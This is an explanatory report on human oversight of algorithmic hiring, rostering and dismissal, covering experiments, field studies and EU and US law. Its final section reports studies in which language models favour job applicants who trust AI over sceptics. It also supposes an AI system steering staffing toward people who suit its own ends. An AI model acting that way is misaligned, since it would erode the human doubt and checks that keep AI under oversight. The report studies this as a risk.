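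Participants first chose without advice. For later vacancies, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance with different amounts of racial bias. The researchers took the moderate levels from tests of real language models and made the severe levels as extreme as possible.

| Software's recommendations | White majority among those chosen, high-status jobs | White majority among those chosen, low-status jobs |
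|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White candidate, one other | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with balanced advice, people chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the software's bias so closely that the difference was not statistically significant. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

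The effect on a single candidate is smaller than 90% suggests because participants had to choose three people. Even someone who followed the software completely would add one person it had not recommended, so the largest possible effect was 50 percentage points. For high-status jobs, a White candidate's chance of an interview was about 95% when the software recommended only White candidates and about 55% when it recommended only non-White candidates. The difference is about 40 points, or four fifths of the maximum.

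The software influenced even participants who thought its recommendations were poor. They were 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no advice.

Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link a racial group with high or low status. Similar tests are used in workplace bias training. For high-status jobs, taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have weakened stereotypes about who suits which job, but there is no clear sign that it made people less willing to follow the software.

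The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nothing shows that they were working recruiters. They had nothing to lose from a bad choice, and the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which they picked the unqualified applicant. More importantly, the four good candidates were equally good, so participants could use the software as a tie-breaker without giving up quality. The experiment shows that people will follow software to a discriminatory shortlist, but not whether they would follow it to a worse candidate. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce the bias of the software they work with.

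### Do overrides improve the choice?

A reviewer who often overrules the software has more control, but she may use it badly. The best field evidence on hiring is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers remained free to hire whom they liked. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available made hires who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

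Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test more or less often, so other differences between them could contribute to the result. Length of stay is also a narrow measure. It matters a great deal in jobs that people leave within months, but a control-room operator who stays for twenty years may still work unsafely.

A small experiment with labour-ward nurses helps explain how experienced managers could make things worse overall. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), 15 nurses managed a simulated ward with advice from a program that had learned from other nurses' decisions. The researchers mixed good recommendations with bad ones. The nurses didn't simply approve whatever the program recommended. They accepted 114 of the 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of the 127 bad ones (88.2%).

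But half of that advice was bad, and few hospitals would buy a program with such a record. Suppose a better program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. Equally skilled nurses would reject 44 of the bad ones, along with about 110 of the 950 good ones. If each rejection of good advice does as much harm as each rejection of bad advice prevents, the ward would be better off without the review. In general, review helps when

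e × c × L > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are bad, c is the share of bad ones the reviewer catches, f is the share of good ones she wrongly rejects, and L is how many times worse it is to let a bad one through than to reject a good one. With the nurses' figures and L = 1, review helps only if more than about 12% of the recommendations are bad. If 5% are bad, L has to be above 2.5.

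For a call centre, L may be close to 1, because hiring the wrong person does about as much harm as passing over the right one. For a night shift in intensive care, it could be in the hundreds. The same habit of overruling the software could therefore be a nuisance in the call centre and an essential protection in intensive care. The formula also leaves out what the reviewer does next. Rejecting a good roster does little harm if she replaces it with another good one.

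### When managers know something the software doesn't

Retailers have run larger experiments, though mostly on stock and prices rather than staff. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with a chain that sells replacement car parts and uses software to make decisions from its data. When the chain let its merchants override the software, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

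A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may have heard about it from suppliers and customers. For a product with ten years of steady sales, the history contains most of what anyone knows about demand, so an override mostly adds noise. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a similar pattern for parts with volatile demand. Managers were somewhat more likely to override the software's stocking advice for those parts, and those overrides improved the decisions.

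George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) therefore suggests letting merchants choose which products to stock and having the software work out how many each shop should get. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a newer field experiment at a spare-parts chain, supports a similar division. Merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the inventory program, instead of changing the program's answer. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the gap between −5.77% and +4.92% doesn't measure the benefit of moving the override to an earlier step. But both results would make sense if people are better at supplying missing facts than at redoing the calculation.

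A ward manager could do the equivalent by telling the program that two new nurses should not share a night shift and letting it rebuild the roster. If she swaps one of them by hand, she may leave Thursday short of staff without noticing. The team leaders at Peru's environmental agency had no such way to pass on what they knew about their analysts.

Managers also override software for reasons that have little to do with what they know. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger adjustments after a poor forecast from an AI system than after an equally poor one from a traditional model. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can overrule them. They found that some interventions helped the business and others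 hurt it. The researchers could partly predict which interventions would help, so a company might be able to allow those and query the rest.

### Managers who overrule the roster

Amazon is testing programs that decide which warehouse workers go to which part of the building, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider investigation. In internal plans, the company expected to use the programs at dozens of North American sites and save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But some managers ignored the recommendations, found ways around them, or asked engineers to turn the automation off.

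BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that some managers complained the software didn't account for urgency and took people away from areas that needed them. One said it ignored differences in what individual workers were good at. Managers also had self-interested reasons for overriding the software, since a manager responsible for one area wants to keep plenty of people in it, whatever the rest of the building needs. Amazon's documents describe sites that kept too many staff and hid hours by editing time records.

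One planning document listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. If Amazon did this, the software would move from recommending (degree 2 on the four-step scale) to degree 3 or 4. Amazon disputes the story's central premise. It told Business Insider that the technology is in a few US warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early document that does not reflect how the system works now.

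According to another of the documents, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its choices. This is partly right, since nobody can observe how a shift would have gone under a plan the manager rejected. But Amazon could enforce the software's plan on a random selection of shifts, leave managers in charge of the others, and compare the results. Peru's agency did roughly this, and the managers there seem to have done better than the software.

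Amazon has come close to enforcement before. In spring 2019 it told managers at one warehouse to rely on a program called AutoFlow, which updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, BloombergQuint reports, but their superiors mostly told them not to. The head of the shipping department at the time recalled that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it. He believed his own team would have done better than the software. AutoFlow was officially at degree 2 or 3, but it was closer to degree 4 in practice because managers mostly didn't have permission to override it.

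Evidence on whether overriding a roster helps the business is thinner than the evidence on stock. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) and two co-authors examine how managers can raise a shop's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Their data cover five years at a grocery chain with more than 500 shops, according to Harvard Business School. The sample is much bigger than Peru's 95 analysts, but it comes from the chain's ordinary records. Managers presumably intervene most in unusual weeks, such as before a holiday or during a flu outbreak, and those weeks would have been different even if nobody had changed the roster.

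### Can a review requirement do harm?

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The requirement still makes a faulty tool look safe, so an agency adopts software that it would otherwise have had to defend. When the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer.

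Uber's fraud reviewers, whose work an Amsterdam court considered little more than symbolic, fit this description well. A recruiter who behaved like the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment would also fit it. Her employer could truthfully report that a person chose every shortlist, even though the shortlists would be about as biased as the software.

One reply is that Green's first step is too general. The labour-ward nurses caught nearly nine tenths of the bad advice, and the merchants improved on the software for growing products. These results support review by people who have relevant knowledge, but most rules don't require reviewers to have any. Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. It can make somebody answerable for the decision, allow for unusual circumstances and give reasons that the person affected can challenge. But a reviewer who merely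 clicks "approve" does none of this, so the second reply also depends on what the reviewer does.

A third, practical objection is that if a government dropped the requirement and changed nothing else, agencies would keep the same tools with nobody watching them. Green instead wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its use. A private employer has no public to approve its rostering software, and a grid company can't leave the night shift empty while it gathers evidence. But the company could easily adopt the narrower idea of testing its reviewers before relying on them.

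### What effective review requires

Time is the most obvious requirement. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025). Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV, to match the pace of real screening. At that speed, one recruiter would need a full 40-hour week to review the 2,404 applications that an average pymetrics vacancy attracts. None of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they can't show how much an extra minute would help. Time is probably necessary but not sufficient, since a recruiter who has an hour for each CV still learns only what is in it.

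She also needs information that the software lacks. Field experiments support this condition the most, because the merchants did better than the software in just the cases where they were likely to know more. In staffing, as in Mira's warehouse, the person with the useful knowledge often lacks the formal power to review. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Research that Wilson and colleagues cite suggests that explanations sometimes reduce overreliance (following wrong advice), but that the benefit depends on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

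Managers can change what the software chose only if they have the authority to override it, and the AutoFlow managers mostly lacked it. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of that authority directly by letting merchants override the tool, and profit fell. An employer that only gives managers an override button should therefore not expect better decisions. The burden of using the button also matters a great deal, because a manager who has to explain every override but never an acceptance will learn to accept the software's choices.

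A reviewer can also make her own judgement before she sees the software's. In a 2021 online experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three ways of making people think before they relied on an AI system. One required people to commit to an answer before they saw the system's suggestion. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance more than only explaining the suggestions did, but people liked them less. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with working recruiters or roster planners.

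Hiring could adopt this easily by hiding the score until the recruiter has marked the CV. It is harder with rosters, because the software is supposed to save planners from drawing them up by hand. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that offers a compromise. It starts from an existing shift plan for a ward of 22 nurses and proposes changes to one shift at a time, such as giving a nurse the day off when it forecasts too many staff. Each proposal comes with a short reason, and the planner accepts or declines it separately, so she can reject one change without rejecting the whole week's changes.

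Recording the first judgement also reveals the software's influence during ordinary work. Suppose a recruiter's first marks differ from the software's recommendations for 100 applicants, and she changes 60 of those marks to match once she sees the recommendations. An employer that stored only her final choices would see the 40 remaining disagreements and might conclude that she judges independently.

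The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two supervisors each review 200 shifts, ten of which the software filled badly, and each change four. One fixes four of the bad shifts, while the other changes four good ones because friends asked her to. Both have an override rate of 2%. To tell them apart, the company would have to record the supervisor's reason and how the shift went, both for every shift they changed and for a sample of those they left alone.

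It could also test supervisors, much as airport security services test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to scans. The system would occasionally propose an operator whose licence has expired. If the supervisor approved the booking, the system would cancel it before it took effect. With five such tests a year, a supervisor who notices only half of the bad suggestions would have about a 3% chance of catching all five.

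## Which staffing decisions do laws and contracts reserve for people?

Laws protect workers from dismissal by software more than they protect applicants or people waiting for a shift. Some require a person to make the decision, some require a person to confirm what the software produced, and others require only that a person be able to stop it. An employer can meet some of these requirements without changing who loses a job.

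### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Firing someone clearly qualifies, and rejecting a job application normally does too.

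Despite this right, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer who relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need to sift them automatically. The contract exception is therefore most useful to large employers in high-volume hiring, where software already has the most control.

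Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer can have somebody click "approve" on every dismissal and then argue that the article doesn't apply. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Ben Wagner named this practice "quasi-automation" in 2019. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the Amsterdam appeal court looked for something similar when it found Uber's fraud reviews to be little more than symbolic. A more careful employer could keep a log that records reviewers opening every file and occasionally overturning a result. A court would then have to find out what the reviewers actually considered, and it would do so only if somebody brought a case.

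In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan. A lender that had the score turned her down. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

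By the same reasoning, a vendor that labels an applicant "do not recommend" could be making the decision if employers almost never hire anyone with that label. The software would then be at degree 2 on the four-step scale by the vendor's description, but at degree 4 in law. However, the judgment was about credit, and an employer can reply that its recruiters also weigh other things. To rebut that, the applicant would need to know how often the employer hires people with that label, which she can't easily find out.

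Regulators can enforce Article 22 without waiting for a worker to sue. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for how it deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system could automatically suspend a driver for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to the permanent closure of his account. The regulator based the fine on Article 22 and on Article 13, which covers what companies must tell people about how their data is used, according to a notice from the board of European data protection regulators, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

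No person reviewed the driver deactivations for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). That makes them easier to challenge than decisions that a reviewer always approves. Uber has appealed the fine.

### Dismissal on platforms

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is stricter about dismissal. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform can't avoid this rule through a contract or the worker's consent.

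The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Amazon's AutoFlow managers, whose superiors mostly told them not to override the program, had no such protection. The platform must give written reasons to a worker who loses her account. If she requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

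A platform could still formally comply by paying someone to approve suspensions all day, since the directive sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the worker. The duty to give specific reasons makes this riskier, because a reviewer who didn't examine the case will struggle to explain the decision, although software can draft the reasons too.

Wrongful suspensions may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is roughly one in seven respondents, although workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

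EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not yet published a draft law, Simet and Bacciarelli report. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

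The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a driver in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany passes a law to implement it. For now, he has to rely on Article 22. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

### The AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

The AI Act covers staffing decisions by ordinary employers as well as platforms, but it doesn't reserve any of those decisions for people. Companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by ignoring the output or stopping the system. Employers that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

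A program that books Ana for the night shift without asking anyone could satisfy these rules, as long as a trained supervisor can understand and overrule it. The act does require people to decide in one area unrelated to staffing. When a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, finds a match, at least two people must normally verify it separately before anyone acts on it.

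An employer could formally comply by naming an overseer, sending her on a course and giving her an override button that she has no time to use. It could also argue that its program is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work, but that exemption excludes programs that profile people, including any that score applicants on their personal characteristics.

The AI Act has a separate high-risk category for safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas or water. This category can include a system that monitors water pressure, but a system that chooses who works in the control room would normally count as employment software.

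Both categories were due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later supported moving the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, these duties don't yet apply to anyone.

The directive protects only platform workers, and the AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, so many workplaces will remain outside both. A conventional employer whose rostering program follows fixed rules may have only the GDPR and ordinary labour law to consider. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still schedule people unfairly or set unreasonable targets.

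The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could close part of this gap with a chapter on algorithmic management. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. The Parliament and national governments could then amend or reject it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review in every sector and to oblige employers to suspend harmful systems.

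### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other US state had such a ban when the legislature passed it, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. That person may use performance evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews, but also the data that produced the software's output.

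In the case of Mira, the warehouse packer in the earlier example, that could require little. The personnel manager could divide the same items by the same hours, get the same low rates and confirm the dismissal. Only the shift supervisor knows that a stopped conveyor caused one of her three warnings, and the law doesn't oblige anybody to ask him. If the manager did ask and concluded that the score was misleading, the employer couldn't use it, so an employer that wants to dismiss Mira has a reason not to ask.

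Earlier drafts were stricter, and one required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 7, a similar bill from 2025, also began stricter. One version barred employers from relying primarily on software for these decisions, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the text that Newsom vetoed that October barred them only from relying solely on it.

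The legislature also removed protections as it revised SB 947. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it cut workers' rights to sue for damages and to receive a copy of their last 12 months of data. Workers can now request only a description of the data the software used. The bill originally covered "deactivation" of "workers", but the main provisions of the final version cover dismissal of "employees". This probably excludes most of California's ride-hailing drivers, whom state law generally treats as independent contractors.

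Employers could also dispute whether they use an automated decision system. The law covers scores that come from data analytics, statistical modelling, machine learning or AI, but excludes calculators and databases. If a warehouse's program divides items by hours, or a railway's program subtracts attendance points, the employer could argue that the program is a calculator, though a prosecutor would presumably call it data analytics.

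Once someone has shown that software was behind a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. But only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring such a case. These officials may not hear of a case, because the employer has to notify the worker only if it admits relying primarily on software.

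The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed 300 people in just over a year. If a Californian warehouse did the same and broke the law once with each dismissal, it would owe $150,000. A court could add punitive damages and legal fees, but the basic penalty is far smaller than Uber's €825 million.

### Hiring and shift assignment

SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, but New York City's Local Law 144 covers both hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An independent auditor must check each year whether the software favours applicants by race or sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. An employer that meets these requirements may let the software reject any number of applicants without a person reading their applications.

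The law is also easy to avoid. It applies only if the software replaces a person's judgement or outweighs every other factor, and the employer decides whether it does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other employers broke the law, doesn't use such software, or decided that a recruiter's involvement exempts it.

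The city has done little to check whether companies comply. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Applicants can also sue under discrimination law, as Derek Mobley did against Workday. That law applies whether a recruiter or a program rejects someone, so employers have a reason to check their software for bias, but the law doesn't require them to have a person make the choice.

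Shift assignment has even less protection, mainly because Article 22 applies only to decisions with a significant effect and each assignment is so small. One lost shift would rarely qualify, though an automated cut in a part-timer's hours from 34 to eight might. The Amsterdam judges, however, counted the assignment of rides as an automated decision, so drivers have a precedent.

| Rule | Hiring | Shift assignment | Dismissal |
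|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software may not reject people alone, with exceptions | The same, if the effect is significant | Software may not dismiss people alone, with exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform must tell applicants about its software | The platform must explain its software and check its effects | A person must decide |
| AI Act (from 2 December 2027) | A trained person must be able to overrule the software | The same, if the software uses workers' behaviour or traits | A trained person must be able to overrule the software |
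| California's SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | No rule | No rule, unless the assignment is a punishment | A person must corroborate the result if it is the main basis |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Annual bias audit and notice to applicants | No rule | No rule |

The difference gives employers a way around the rules on dismissal. Suppose Mira's employer stops sending termination notices and has its scheduling program give the best hours to the fastest packers. Mira's week shrinks from 40 hours to eight, and she resigns. SB 947 doesn't define discipline, so a prosecutor could argue that the cut was a punishment. The employer would answer that the program was matching staff to demand. If that answer held, no reviewer would have had to corroborate the program's decision.

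The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem because, as Wang notes, it covers restrictions on access to assignments as well as closed accounts. But its right to an explanation and a review does not extend to people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation. That regulation requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings and handle complaints, but not to reveal details that would let people manipulate the rankings. A freelancer who slowly slips down the rankings may also have no single decision to contest.

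Courts have occasionally protected people's access to shifts without reserving staffing decisions for people. In 2020, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. The rule was unlawful because it treated every absence alike, and it would have been unlawful even if a person had applied it.

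### What contracts add

A union contract can regulate shifts much more closely than these laws do. Many American power companies' contracts set the order in which software phones repair crews, and the air traffic controllers' 2016 contract had an appendix on how to configure the scheduling program. Such contracts can take the choice away from both the manager and the software, because the union and the employer have agreed in advance on how to make it.

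German law gives employees similar influence even without a union contract. An employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement on when shifts start and end, and on any technology suited to monitoring people's behaviour or performance. This gives workers a say in the weights and rules that produce each roster, but doesn't require a person to review it.

Few American workers know of a provision in their union contract on automated management or surveillance. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) presents a survey of 1,634 union members from January and February 2025, in which 38% reported at least one such provision and 42% didn't know. If those who gave an answer were right, between 38% and 80% of those surveyed have one. About one American employee in ten belongs to a union, so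 about 4% of all employees are union members who know of such a provision.

The most common provision, which 23% of members reported, requires the employer to tell workers before it introduces new tools. Between 12% and 18% reported each of the others, which include the right to correct data and the right to dispute a decision. None of the provisions in the survey reserves a decision for a person. The right to dispute a decision comes closest, but the worker has to know that software was involved and then object.

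Surprisingly, members with older contracts were more likely to report a provision, at 51% for contracts from 2021 or earlier, 23% for those from 2022 and 36% for those from 2024 or 2025. The difference may reflect what members know more than what unions have negotiated, since the survey didn't check anyone's contract. Members who reported a provision were more likely to feel that they had a say over technology at work, but Equitable Growth cautions that the provisions may not be the cause.

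A contract can also weaken a worker's legal protection. A union in California may waive SB 947 if the waiver is explicit and the contract "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that phrase. A strong union could trade the waiver for a better procedure, such as an interview with the shift supervisor before any dismissal, but a weak one might accept little more than a promise of notice.

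### Do the rules protect the public?

Nearly all of these rules protect people whom software rejected, penalised or dismissed. In critical work, software can also wrongly choose someone who is unqualified, exhausted or dangerous. Suppose a grid company's screening program rejects an honest applicant and passes one with a forged certificate. The honest applicant can invoke Article 22. The applicant with the forged certificate has no reason to complain, and the people who depend on the grid have no right to, because the decision wasn't about them.

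There are exceptions. The US rule that a named official must approve unescorted access to a nuclear plant is meant to keep dangerous people out. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to assess risks to fundamental rights and to health and safety, including the health and safety of people other than workers. A company selling rostering software for control rooms would arguably have to consider what happens if its program fills a night shift with exhausted operators. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, this duty wouldn't apply to a program that assigns people only by availability and accreditation.

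The EU also has a directive on the resilience of critical entities, such as power companies and hospitals. It requires them to consider which staff perform critical functions, who should have access to sensitive sites and systems, and whose background to check. It doesn't require a person to make these decisions, so a company could let software clear everyone whose background check found no problems.

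Some of California's new laws are meant to protect public safety, but they regulate the work itself. According to Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, one law keeps decisions in clinical settings with licensed health workers, and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A hospital therefore can't let AI take over a nurse's clinical decisions, but the clinical law doesn't stop it from using software to choose which nurse works a given shift.

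SB 947 doesn't apply where a federal law or contract requires or reasonably needs staffing software for developing aircraft or defence products. This exemption doesn't cover dismissals unrelated to such a requirement. Where the exemption applies, software could dismiss a defence engineer without the human check that a shop assistant would be entitled to.

Protecting workers can also conflict with protecting the public. Suppose an Italian nurse-booking app receives an alert at midnight that a nurse has lost her licence. If the directive covers her, only a person can decide to suspend her account, so she could claim a morning shift before anyone in the office sees the alert. The company could prevent this by having someone on duty all night, or perhaps by having the app block shifts that require a licence while leaving her account open, although a court might treat that as a restriction too.

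SB 947 handles urgent cases better, possibly by accident, because its definition of an automated decision system excludes "identity and access management tools". A Californian grid company could therefore let software lock an operator out of the control system as soon as it detects suspicious activity, and have a person decide later whether the operator keeps their job.

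## Could an AI system steer who holds critical jobs?

If screening software slightly favoured one kind of applicant year after year, probably nobody would notice, including the people it rejected. By contrast, an operator whose log-in stops working knows at once that something has happened.

Software steers staffing when it consistently favours people with a trait that has little to do with how well they would do the work. The skew may be unintended, a person may have set the software to favour certain people, or an AI system may favour people who suit its own ends. Researchers have found unintended skews in many language models, and governments have deliberately filtered staff with much cruder tools. There is no documented case of an AI system steering staffing for its own ends.

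### A skew nobody intended

A learned model can unintentionally skew hiring without any special access if an employer lets it decide which applicants a recruiter sees. One possible cause is self-preference, where a model favors text it wrote itself. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference of this kind that is independent of the candidate's quality.

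Training can also skew a model's hiring choices unintentionally. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the stage of training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring and those of gender and race towards higher odds. An employer that upgrades to a newer model might therefore change whom it hires without changing any settings.

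The finding most relevant to critical work concerns people's attitudes to AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model lightly rewrite the self-introduction in each of 566 real CVs from 24 occupations. It produced four versions of each CV. One expressed confidence in AI, a sceptical one showed knowledge of AI but insisted on human checks, one mentioned AI neutrally, and one didn't mention it. Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV.

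The researchers scored each model by subtracting losses from wins, so 0 means no preference and 100 means the same choice every time. All seven models chose the AI-trusting version more often than the sceptical one, with scores from 42 to 81. GPT-4o's score of 81 means it chose the trusting applicant about nine times in ten. The models consistently marked down caution, but enthusiasm didn't reliably help, since some chose the neutral version more often than the trusting one.

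Real applicants differ in more than one paragraph. When the models compared different people from the same occupation, GPT-4o's score fell from 81 to 6, and the other models scored from 1 to 19. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect is usually too weak to override real differences in qualifications. It would matter most between candidates who are nearly equal.

A simulation explored what such hiring might lead to. GPT-4o played all five members of each company board, and the boards voted on 154 proposals, some of which had a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations. Boards of AI-trusting members approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while boards of sceptics approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions to AI agents.

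The simulation's result was partly built in, because the instructions for trusting members described human judgement as often slow or biased and AI as objective. Real managers vary more. Still, the models marked down a trait that a grid company might want in a control room, where somebody has to doubt the software when it is wrong.

Simple instructions did not fix the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI, it began to prefer neutral applicants to trusting ones. They also had it score skills, impact and professionalism separately, with attitude recorded elsewhere. This cut its preference for AI-trusting applicants over those who never mentioned AI from 81 to 14, but its preference for neutral applicants over sceptics fell only from 79 to 78.

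### A person who sets the filter

Deliberate steering requires access to what shapes the software's choices, such as its criteria, pass mark, training examples or instructions. An administrator at a grid company could change that company's settings. An engineer at a vendor might affect hundreds of employers, and someone at the company that trains the underlying model could build in a preference that wouldn't appear in any employer's settings.

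People screened job candidates for their political views long before language models existed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *An Investigation of Allegations of Politicized Hiring by Monica Goodling* (2008) describes how Goodling, an official at the US Department of Justice, looked up candidates in a news database. Her predecessor had given her a search string that combined a candidate's name with terms such as "republican", "abortion" and "iraq". Such research was lawful for political appointments, but Goodling also used it for career posts. For would-be immigration judges, she added terms such as "asylum" and "border".

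The software only informed her (degree 1 on the four-step scale), and she or a colleague had to read the results for each candidate. A language model could read them for every applicant and return a score.

Turkey used software to filter its armed forces, where the work is critical. After a failed coup in July 2016, the authorities looked for followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric they blamed for it. A rear admiral designed the "FETÖ-Meter", a scoring program in Excel. According to *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations*, a press release from the civil liberties group Statewatch, the program has 97 main criteria and 290 sub-criteria, and a special navy unit operates it. Daily Sabah (2018), a Turkish newspaper that presents the system favourably, reported that it had helped the authorities examine 810,000 serving and retired officers and their relatives.

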